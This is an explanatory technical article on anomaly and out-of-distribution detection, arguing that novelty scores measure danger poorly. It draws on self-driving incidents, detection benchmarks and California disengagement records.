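# Learning which anomalies matter when novel situations mostly turn out harmless

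## Novelty, anomaly and consequence

A machine-learning system learns from a finite set of examples and then encounters inputs unlike them. Most of these unfamiliar inputs do no harm, but a few come just before an accident. Researchers in anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection develop methods for recognizing unusual inputs. It is a different problem to determine which unusual inputs matter, so that a system can reserve its caution for those. Much of the public evidence on this problem comes from self-driving cars, which encounter unusual things on open roads and whose makers and regulators publish some records of what followed.

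One of the best-known odd encounters happened in or before 2014, when a test car from Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, came upon an elderly woman in a motorized wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom. Johnson (2014) reported in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* that the car stopped and would not go any farther. But John Krafcik, who later ran the project, said the car waited until the way was clear and then drove on, according to WardsAuto. Neither account mentions an injury.

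The other event happened on what looked like an ordinary weekday morning, January 23, 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., five cars were queued at a stop sign by an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A 9-year-old got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a large SUV. A driverless Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph hit her, causing minor injuries. These details come from a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

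*Novelty* is how unlike the training data or past experience an input is, regardless of what follows from it. *Consequence* is the expected harm if the system carries on as it would have done, with the severity of each bad outcome weighted by its probability. The duck scene was about as novel as street scenes get, but none of the danger came from the duck or the broom. The car had to avoid a person moving about in the road, which its software had to do anyway. Waymo's engineers make much the same point about a dog-powered skateboard in *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015). They never programmed a response to such a thing, but the software detected a person and how that person was moving, and the car slowed and gave them space.

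The school queue is the reverse case. Cars line up outside schools every weekday, so a detector of unusual scenes would probably have flagged nothing until the child appeared. Anticipating the danger required knowing that children tend to get out of the cars in such a queue and that a tall vehicle hides them. Johnson mentions an early study by the consultancy KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research that identified this kind of knowledge as hard to build in. Its example was a ball bouncing into the street, which may mean a child is coming after it.

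It is still unclear how much better a driver could have done in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, while in the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison seems to cover reaction once the child was visible, and leaves out whether a driver who expected children would already have been going slower.

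### What the technical words mean

An *anomaly* is an input or event that a system or an observer marks as unusual. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data, where "distribution" means the probabilities with which various inputs, and the right answers to them, turn up. If X stands for the input and Y for the right answer, training data follow some joint distribution P(X, Y), and OOD data follow another. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, split the difference in two:

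- In *covariate shift* only the appearance changes. P(X) differs from training, but the right answer for a given input, P(Y|X), stays as it was. Their example is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, shown to a model that has only seen dogs on grass. It is still a dog.
- In *semantic shift* the right answer changes. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs meets a fox, and neither of its labels is correct.

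*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from driving. A vision model trained on daytime images and used at night faces covariate shift. A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market is outside the conditions the car was designed for, and if the sign belongs to no category the model knows, it is also a semantic shift. An input can show both covariate and semantic shift, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes.

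Neither the appearance axis nor the semantic axis measures harm. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from a car's camera, so a change in appearance alone can be fatal. A car that mistakes a roadside fox for a dog has made a semantic error, but the error doesn't change whether the car should brake.

Authors use all these words inconsistently. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complained that the differences "often confuse readers and practitioners". To see why, suppose a model has learned what horses look like and then encounters a zebra.

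Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, call a zebra an anomaly because it comes from outside the distribution of horses. They would call a new breed of horse a novelty, and a Falabella, a rare miniature breed, an outlier. Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, use "anomaly" for inputs unrelated to the training classes and "novelty" for new classes that resemble them, so their zebra would presumably be a novelty. Yang and colleagues treat detecting novelties and detecting semantic anomalies as the same task, but see a difference in attitude. People who look for anomalies tend to suspect error or fraud, while people who look for novelties want something to learn from. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) ties anomaly detection to covariate shift alone, so a zebra is not an anomaly under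 its definition.

These differences in meaning matter because results for one meaning often don't carry over to another. Masana and colleagues expected unrelated inputs to be easier to detect than related new classes, so a good score on unrelated inputs is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on related new classes. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of "out-of-distribution" and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. The broad senses are enough for questions of danger. Novelty is a property of the input, and an anomaly is something that a person or system has flagged, so knowing that an input is novel or anomalous doesn't settle what will happen next.

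### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet of cars meets 100,000 novel events, 100 of which would cause harm without intervention. That share, one in a thousand, is the *base rate*. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and, if anything, overstate the detector's accuracy.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
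| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The detector here raises 4,995 *false alarms*, which are cautious responses to harmless events, and has five *misses*, which are harmful events that draw no caution. Its *recall*, the share of harmful events it catches, is 95%. Its *precision*, the share of alarms raised by harmful events, is 95 out of 5,090, or 1.9%.

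Because so few novel events are harmful, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of harmful events and 95% of harmless ones is still wrong in 98% of its alarms. The alarms are informative, since a flagged event is almost 19 times as likely to be harmful as a novel event picked at random, but the probability that it is harmful is still under 2%.

In symbols, with base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f,

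precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, f. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.5%, would raise it to 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless event in a thousand.

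Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a paper about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, introduces the general point with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

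Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records and has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, the security officer would get around 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, again a precision of about 2%.

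Axelsson argued that by that stage nobody would care when the alarm went off. The evidence was indirect, because no one had tested this with intrusion detectors. Studies in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson also cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it for no reason.

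Machine-learning papers also often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The detector in the example gives only a yes or a no, and if ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.95. It has this high AUROC even though 98% of its alarms are false, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. With ten times as many harmless events, the AUROC would stay at 0.95 while precision fell to 0.19%.

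Precision can also make a detector look better than it is, depending on which class counts as "positive". In the anomaly benchmarks that Yang and colleagues describe, normal cases may be the positive class. Scored that way, the same detector has a precision of 99.99%, because only five of the 94,910 events it passes are harmful. Readers need to know which class is positive to interpret such a figure.

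A detector with low precision can still be useful. If slowing down has little downside and the possible harm is grave, a 1.9% chance of that harm may be enough reason to slow down. Precision also counts a scraped bumper and a death equally, as one harmful event each, whereas expected harm weights events by their severity.

### Two simple policies that fail

The simplest way to avoid misses is to treat every novelty as dangerous. In the example above, that means 99,900 needless interventions to prevent 100 harms. Google's early self-driving cars tended to be too cautious in this way. Johnson described cars that shut down in confusing situations, and a researcher had to take the wheel and step on the gas. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team fixing the software, told Johnson that if a car is always yielding, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day."

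A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 tested a milder form of the policy. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

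Waymo had set up the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and said they had worked in smaller outages. The base-rate arithmetic assumes that novel events arrive one at a time, but here a single cause knocked out traffic signals across a large part of the city at once, and the requests all went to the same people. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively, which in effect classified this kind of novelty as usually harmless.

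The opposite policy is to ignore novelty and carry on. In the worked example, it would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss all 100 harmful events. No company follows this policy fully, but an incident in San Antonio on April 20, 2026 shows the danger of a similar approach. An empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car "proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reported that the water swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

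In this case, the car detected the anomaly but responded as if it were a less serious one, perhaps a large puddle. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. Its interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, but did not change how the cars judged the hazard.

A second recall that summer followed an incident on May 18, 2026, when seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which may have combined: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the cars noticed at least one hazard but ranked a smaller danger above a larger one. Waymo's software update improved recognition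 of construction zones and gave them more weight against other freeway hazards. The update repaired part of a *consequence ranker*, a model or rule that orders events by expected harm rather than by novelty, but only for one type of hazard.

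## Why novelty scores are poor measures of danger

Novelty scores are an appealing way to rank hazards because engineers can compute them from the trained model and its training data, without any record of what went wrong on the road. The ranking would work if unusual inputs were the ones the model gets wrong, and if those errors were the ones that do damage. Researchers have often tested the link between novelty and error, mostly with image classifiers. Their tests rarely involve damage, because errors such as labeling a photo of a frog as a ship have no harmful consequences.

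### What the main scores compute

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and then turns the features into one number per class, a *logit*. A larger logit means more support for that class. The softmax function converts the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, max_c p(c | x), which is the probability of the class the network picks. A low value counts as a sign of trouble. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline for two separate tasks, detecting misclassified inputs and detecting OOD inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, the score had an AUROC of 0.93 for telling the network's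 correct answers from its wrong ones, and 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 photos from photos of landscapes and other scenes.

Taken at face value, though, the probabilities are misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits fairly well (AUROC 0.90), because real digits usually scored even higher.

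The *energy* score tries to recover something that softmax throws away. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and horses, and gives these logits to two pictures:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | 10, 5, 2 | 5, 0, −3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.993 | 0.993 |
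| Energy | −10.007 | −5.007 |

The network is equally sure that both pictures show a cat rather than a dog or a horse. But picture B has much less support for any of the three, which might mean that it shows something else. The energy of an input, in its simplest form, is

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)),

and higher energy counts as more suspicious. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, which is how the overall size of the logits drops out of softmax. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), on classifying plant diseases, gives the same reason for preferring energy, and notes that it needs no retraining.

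*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) contains a real pair much like the invented one. A CIFAR-10 photo and a photo of a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut the share mistaken for familiar from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

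Other scores look at the features instead of the logits. The best known uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They ran the training images through the network and averaged the features for each class, giving a center μ_c. They also computed one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which records how much the features vary, and vary together, within a class. The score for a new input with features h(x) is its squared distance to the nearest center:

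D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. If two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 9, an input 3 units from the center along the first has a squared distance of 9, while an input 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 1.

In one test, Lee and colleagues showed house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10 photos. With thresholds set to pass 95% of the CIFAR-10 photos, the softmax score caught 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score caught 55%. Combining several layers of the network and slightly altering each input before scoring it raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%.

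*Likelihood* scores don't require a classifier. Engineers train a generative model to learn a probability density p(x) over images, and treat images with low density as unfamiliar. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of pixel values in the image. A lower score means the model assigns the image a higher density.

The likelihood a generative model assigns to an input can fail badly as a measure of novelty, even though it seems like the most direct one. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photos. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. Images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. With 3,072 values per image, the unfamiliar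 images scored better by about 3,300 bits. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photos. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in two other kinds of generative model, and for Glow-type models they traced it partly to the variance of the pixels.

None of these four formulas has a term for harm. A camera image of a mattress on the road gets the same score whether the car is doing 10 mph or 60.

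### Errors on familiar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that people who build safety monitors should aim at errors rather than novelty. A monitor here is a component that watches a network while it runs and rejects inputs on which its answer is unsafe. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the right one, the scope of the model is the set of inputs it gets right,

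D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Guérin and colleagues use the term *out-of-model-scope detection* for rejecting the inputs that a network gets wrong. An out-of-distribution monitor is designed to reject inputs from outside the training distribution instead, so it raises false alarms over unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly and misses familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

Deciding where the training distribution ends is also partly subjective. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photos in steps, and their network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The photos don't obviously become OOD at any particular step. Identifying errors doesn't require this judgment, because anyone with labeled images can check the network's answers.

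They then asked how well a perfect OOD detector would catch errors. They didn't need to build one, because they already knew which collection each image came from. They paired each of three familiar collections with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Testing two network designs on each of these 27 OOD datasets gave 54 scenarios.

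The perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios even with new classes, the easiest case for such a detector. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many inputs that the network classified correctly.

The 7% depends on how many of the test images are novel, and it probably understates the problem. Suppose a network gets 94% of familiar images right and every new-class image wrong. On a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 600 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on novel ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images are novel, the network makes 594 errors on familiar images and 100 on novel ones, and the same detector catches only 14% of the errors.

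Guérin and colleagues warn that very good out-of-distribution (OOD) detection results can give a false impression of safety. A developer could report a perfect OOD score for a system that fails to catch most of its own errors.

OOD benchmarks can also lead developers to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking by OOD detection differed from the ranking by error detection. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of errors, but the OOD results did not show this.

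Guérin and colleagues also suggest an easy improvement, which is to leave out the images the network gets wrong when a monitor learns what "safe" looks like. Monitors usually learn this from all the training images, including those few errors (127 out of 50,000 in one case). With the errors left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. This small gain comes from no longer counting familiar images as safe when the network fails on them.

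### Elaborate detectors against the softmax baseline

When the goal is to detect a classifier's errors, the old softmax baseline is hard to beat, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Several research communities had been working on ways to tell when a classifier is wrong, but each used its own tests and they seldom compared their methods. Jaeger and colleagues tested all these methods on one benchmark.

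To score each method, they sorted the inputs by its confidence, accepted only the most confident share, and computed the error rate among those accepted. Averaging this error rate over every possible share gives the *area under the risk-coverage curve*, where lower is better. A method can improve its score by making fewer errors or by giving lower confidence to the errors it makes.

The benchmark used six image collections, among them wildlife-camera photos and biomedical images. It covered new images of the usual kind, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range. (In some cases the best baseline averaged the softmax output over 50 runs, with parts of the network randomly switched off each time.)

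OOD methods performed better on new classes unrelated to the task, but sometimes only slightly. When a house-number classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 photos, the average error rate was 4.9% with Mahalanobis distance and 5.3% with softmax. On wildlife photos with an unseen subtype shift, it was 17% with Mahalanobis distance and 7.1% with softmax. Choosing Mahalanobis distance for its 0.4-point advantage on the first test would therefore have raised the error rate on the wildlife photos by about 10 points.

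Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had worsened the baseline's results. Modern networks often produce softmax values so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, which erases their order. For one network on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the outputs. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Some of the reported advantage of newer detectors may therefore be due to rounding in the baseline.

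Elaborate detectors may still be better at recognizing new kinds of object, which is what many of their inventors wanted. This is difficult to test because photos of a new class often differ from the training photos in style too. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduced a test set that removes most of this confusion. Its familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and its new ones came from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K was drawn from, so both had the same style.

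Much of the work was deciding what counted as new. An earlier test set had treated "pastry dough" as a new class, although ImageNet-1K already has "dough". Violas look like violins, and nearly every photo of an Aqualung, a breathing device, shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet-1K class. After removing such cases, partly by hand, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes. They ran nine detectors on 13 networks, and these are some of the average AUROCs:

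| Score | Detecting new classes | Detecting errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.659 |

The best detector beat softmax by less than 0.01 at finding new classes, and none beat it at finding errors. The Mahalanobis score did badly at both, though it had done very well in its inventors' tests. ViM had beaten softmax by 0.043 on an older test set whose images came from a different source, but that lead disappeared here.

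The maximum logit was slightly better than softmax at finding new classes but worse at finding errors, even though every new-class image counts as an error. Yang and colleagues found that it ranked the new-class images no lower than softmax did. Its advantage came from giving higher confidence to familiar images that the network had misclassified. This raises the score on an OOD benchmark because the images are familiar, but a safety monitor should give them lower confidence.

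They also found that the newer detectors respond more strongly to a change of style than to a change of subject. The network still recognized a zoomed-in photo of an ostrich with 98% confidence. Softmax rated the zoomed-in photo as more familiar than 95% of the new-class images. ViM rated the original photo as more familiar than over 99% of them, but the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 62%. In another test, ViM rated a sketch of a known object as stranger than an ordinary photo of an unknown one about 68% of the time. A car using such a detector could raise more alarms over familiar objects in odd light than over an unknown object in plain view.

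### Do the scores even measure novelty?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that the popular scores don't really measure novelty. Softmax and energy scores reflect how unsure a network is about which known class to choose. Mahalanobis distance reflects how far an input's features are from those of the training images. An input can come from a different distribution and still pass both tests, because the network was trained only to separate known classes, not to learn what distinguishes other things from them.

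One of their experiments shows how this happens. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Because its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, the dogs' features almost overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, confidently classified dogs as trucks.

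A network can also be uncertain about familiar kinds of images. Many ImageNet photos contain several objects, any of which could be the right label, so a network is reasonably unsure about them. Uncertainty scores barely separated these photos from photos of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, softmax scores also accepted 66.5% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images across 14 networks and three OOD sets.

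Li and colleagues estimated how much a better score could help by training a linear classifier on the features of familiar and OOD images together. They count whatever this "oracle" failed to separate as irreducible error. That is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate more, but the oracle was trained on OOD images that a deployed detector would not have in advance.

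They also found that the Mahalanobis score leaves much of what the network has learned unused. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD set made the score worse on others, so an engineer would have to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect in order to choose them.

Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. The largest model Li and colleagues tested, a vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, still had over 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. With maximum logit as the novelty score, the share of new-class images that passed as familiar fell from 80% for a mid-sized standard network to 45% for the largest model. Li and colleagues read these results as evidence that scale can't fix a mismatch in what the scores measure, but a developer might reasonably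 care more that misses fell by almost half.

Another popular remedy is *outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The idea is to show the network many unrelated images during training and teach it to be unsure about them. For a classifier, training minimizes

E_in[−log p(y | x)] + λ · E_out[H(U, p(· | x′))].

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers on familiar images x with labels y. In the second, x′ is an auxiliary outlier, U is the distribution that gives every class equal probability, and H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the network's answer moves away from U. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

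In the original experiments, using a large collection of web images as outliers raised a CIFAR-10 network's average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 on test sets that did not overlap with the outliers. At a threshold that caught 95% of anomalies, the false alarm rate on familiar images fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. But the tests had one anomaly for every five familiar images. If only one input in a thousand were an anomaly, a 9.5% false alarm rate would make about 99% of alarms false.

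Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with different outliers. It again improved detection on most of the new-class test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes in a changed style. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen λ to keep this effect negligible. The training procedure may explain the difference, since Hendrycks and colleagues mostly added outliers in a short final stage, while Li and colleagues trained with them for 100 epochs.

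Most novel events are harmless, and a good driver copes with them. Teaching a network caution by training it to be unsure about a broad sample of oddities can make it less accurate when the style of its inputs changes, so it makes errors on harmless novelties.

Adding an explicit "anything else" class has a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the "anything else" class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues say that collecting representative examples is unrealistic in settings like autonomous driving, where each out-of-distribution input is different.

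They raise a more general objection to likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) rather than in-distribution (ID) depend on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID). A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar data follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD data follow one centered on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same low likelihood, although 2 is a typical OOD value and −2 is almost certainly familiar.

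Their objection is strongest for new things that resemble known ones. As a remedy, they propose estimating the probability that an input came from a different distribution, which would give a better novelty score. But Guérin and colleagues' perfect detector already correctly identified which images came from a different distribution, and it still missed errors.

### What novelty can still contribute

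Novelty does carry information about error. Accuracy fell steadily as Guérin and colleagues brightened their photos, and a network cannot correctly classify an input from a class it wasn't trained to recognize. A novelty score is also worth keeping alongside any model that predicts failures, to flag inputs unlike that model's training examples, where its predictions are probably least reliable.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) supports this with evidence from language models. Guard models, which check prompts and responses for safety problems, often fail on types of problem absent from their training. A monitor that combined a small guard model with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector did better than a guard model 20 times larger on its own. The monitor flags a conversation if either component flags it, so at fixed thresholds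 adding the detector can only add alarms. The test conversations were also not OOD relative to the underlying language models' pretraining data, so they may not show what happens with something entirely new.

Other work tries to improve the novelty scores themselves. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) uses diffusion models, a kind of generative model. It combines the size of the model's score function, which is the slope of the log-density at an input, with a measure of how the density curves there, rather than using likelihood alone. The method comes close to the accuracy of the strongest diffusion-based detectors with about a tenth of the computation, and it also detects changes of task in simulated robot control. Faster and more accurate detection would make novelty more useful as one input to a consequence ranker, but it would still not measure harm.

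*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) comes closer to measuring danger by trying to predict when an object detector, the software that finds people and things in a camera image, has missed a person. Its monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from a large general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a warning.

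On a standard set of photos, the object detector found 64.3% of the people. It found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted at a 5% false positive rate. The monitor also beat out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods by large margins on six sets of images in other visual styles. The gain seems to come from predicting a specific failure, since the detector can miss a person in an ordinary scene.

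Even this monitor ranks errors without regard to their consequences. It treats failing to detect a person on a bench behind the car the same as failing to detect one stepping off the curb in front of it. To learn the difference, a system needs records of what happened next, which driving logs at least partly contain but photo collections lack.

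## What self-driving disengagement records show

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads record *disengagements*, the moments when a person or the system itself ends automated driving. These records could be useful for training a consequence ranker, because in many of them a trained driver thought something was about to go wrong. There is also a long public series of them, because California required companies to report disengagements from 2014 until 2026. However, people take over for many reasons besides danger, so a disengagement alone doesn't show that the situation was dangerous.

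### Who takes over, and why

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to state whether each disengagement was started by the automated system, the test driver in the seat, a remote operator or a passenger.

Drivers sometimes take over because of danger, as when the car is heading for a cyclist and does not seem to be slowing. Sometimes a system fault, such as a failed sensor, makes the software hand back control. Many takeovers are planned because the driver wants to turn somewhere the system can't. Drivers also take over for comfort, as when the ride is jerky, or out of habit, as when they never let the car pass a truck by itself. These reasons can overlap. A driver who dislikes late braking may take over early, so nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped.

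In its report to California for 2016, Waymo wrote that it told test drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, whether for ride comfort, vehicle safety or the erratic behavior of other road users. Its software also handed over control to alert drivers and engineers to "any minor anomalies", and Waymo did not regard many of these handovers as failures. Some disengagements therefore showed that something was unusual but gave little indication that it was dangerous.

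A *casual disengagement* is a takeover that no fault or danger made necessary. Telling these apart from other disengagements usually requires estimating what the car would have done next.

### What the law counted

California formerly counted a deactivation in a car with a test driver as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. In a driverless car, the deactivation had to be necessary for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, chose this wording so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement", according to Waymo's report, quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*.

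Engineers generally use "disengagement" more broadly than the reporting law does. Waymo's system recorded and flagged every time a test driver chose to take manual control, whether or not the law required a report. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, define a disengagement as any event in which the vehicle leaves autonomous mode and gives control to the driver. They describe earlier research that used the DMV data and treated each disengagement as a system failure. That convention is reasonable for reliability statistics, but the DMV data should contain only the events that companies judged reportable, so the broad definition doesn't match them.

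Even the regulator has blurred the two definitions. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the California DMV wrote that the old rule had covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the text of that rule was narrower. Some companies may have reported all such deactivations anyway, which would make the series even harder to interpret.

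### Why raw counts do not measure safety

The disengagement rates that companies reported for 2018 varied widely. Waymo drove more than 11,000 miles per disengagement, General Motors' Cruise about 5,000 and Apple 1.1, according to Gardner Business Media's *Waymo Fares Best in Self-Driving Vehicle Disengagement Report*. It is hard to believe that Apple's cars were 10,000 times worse than Waymo's, though they may well have been worse. The companies also described causes differently. Automotive Fleet noted that Waymo attributed many events to an unwanted maneuver by the car, while Apple gave vaguer reasons such as "manual takeover", which means little more than that a disengagement occurred.

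Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic", because teams reported different things, the events differed in importance, and some roads were much harder than others. The Robot Report also reported the complaint that the vague legal definition of a disengagement had let companies avoid reporting certain events.

Differences in how companies instruct their drivers would distort the counts even if everyone reported honestly. Suppose two companies run identical cars on identical roads. One tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of unease, and they take over every 200 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to, and they take over every 2,000 miles. The second company's figure is ten times better, although its drivers leave themselves less time to prevent a crash. Changes in a single company's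 figure are somewhat more informative, since its instructions probably change less. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000 in a year, which may reflect better software, but could also reflect easier routes or drivers who had come to trust the car.

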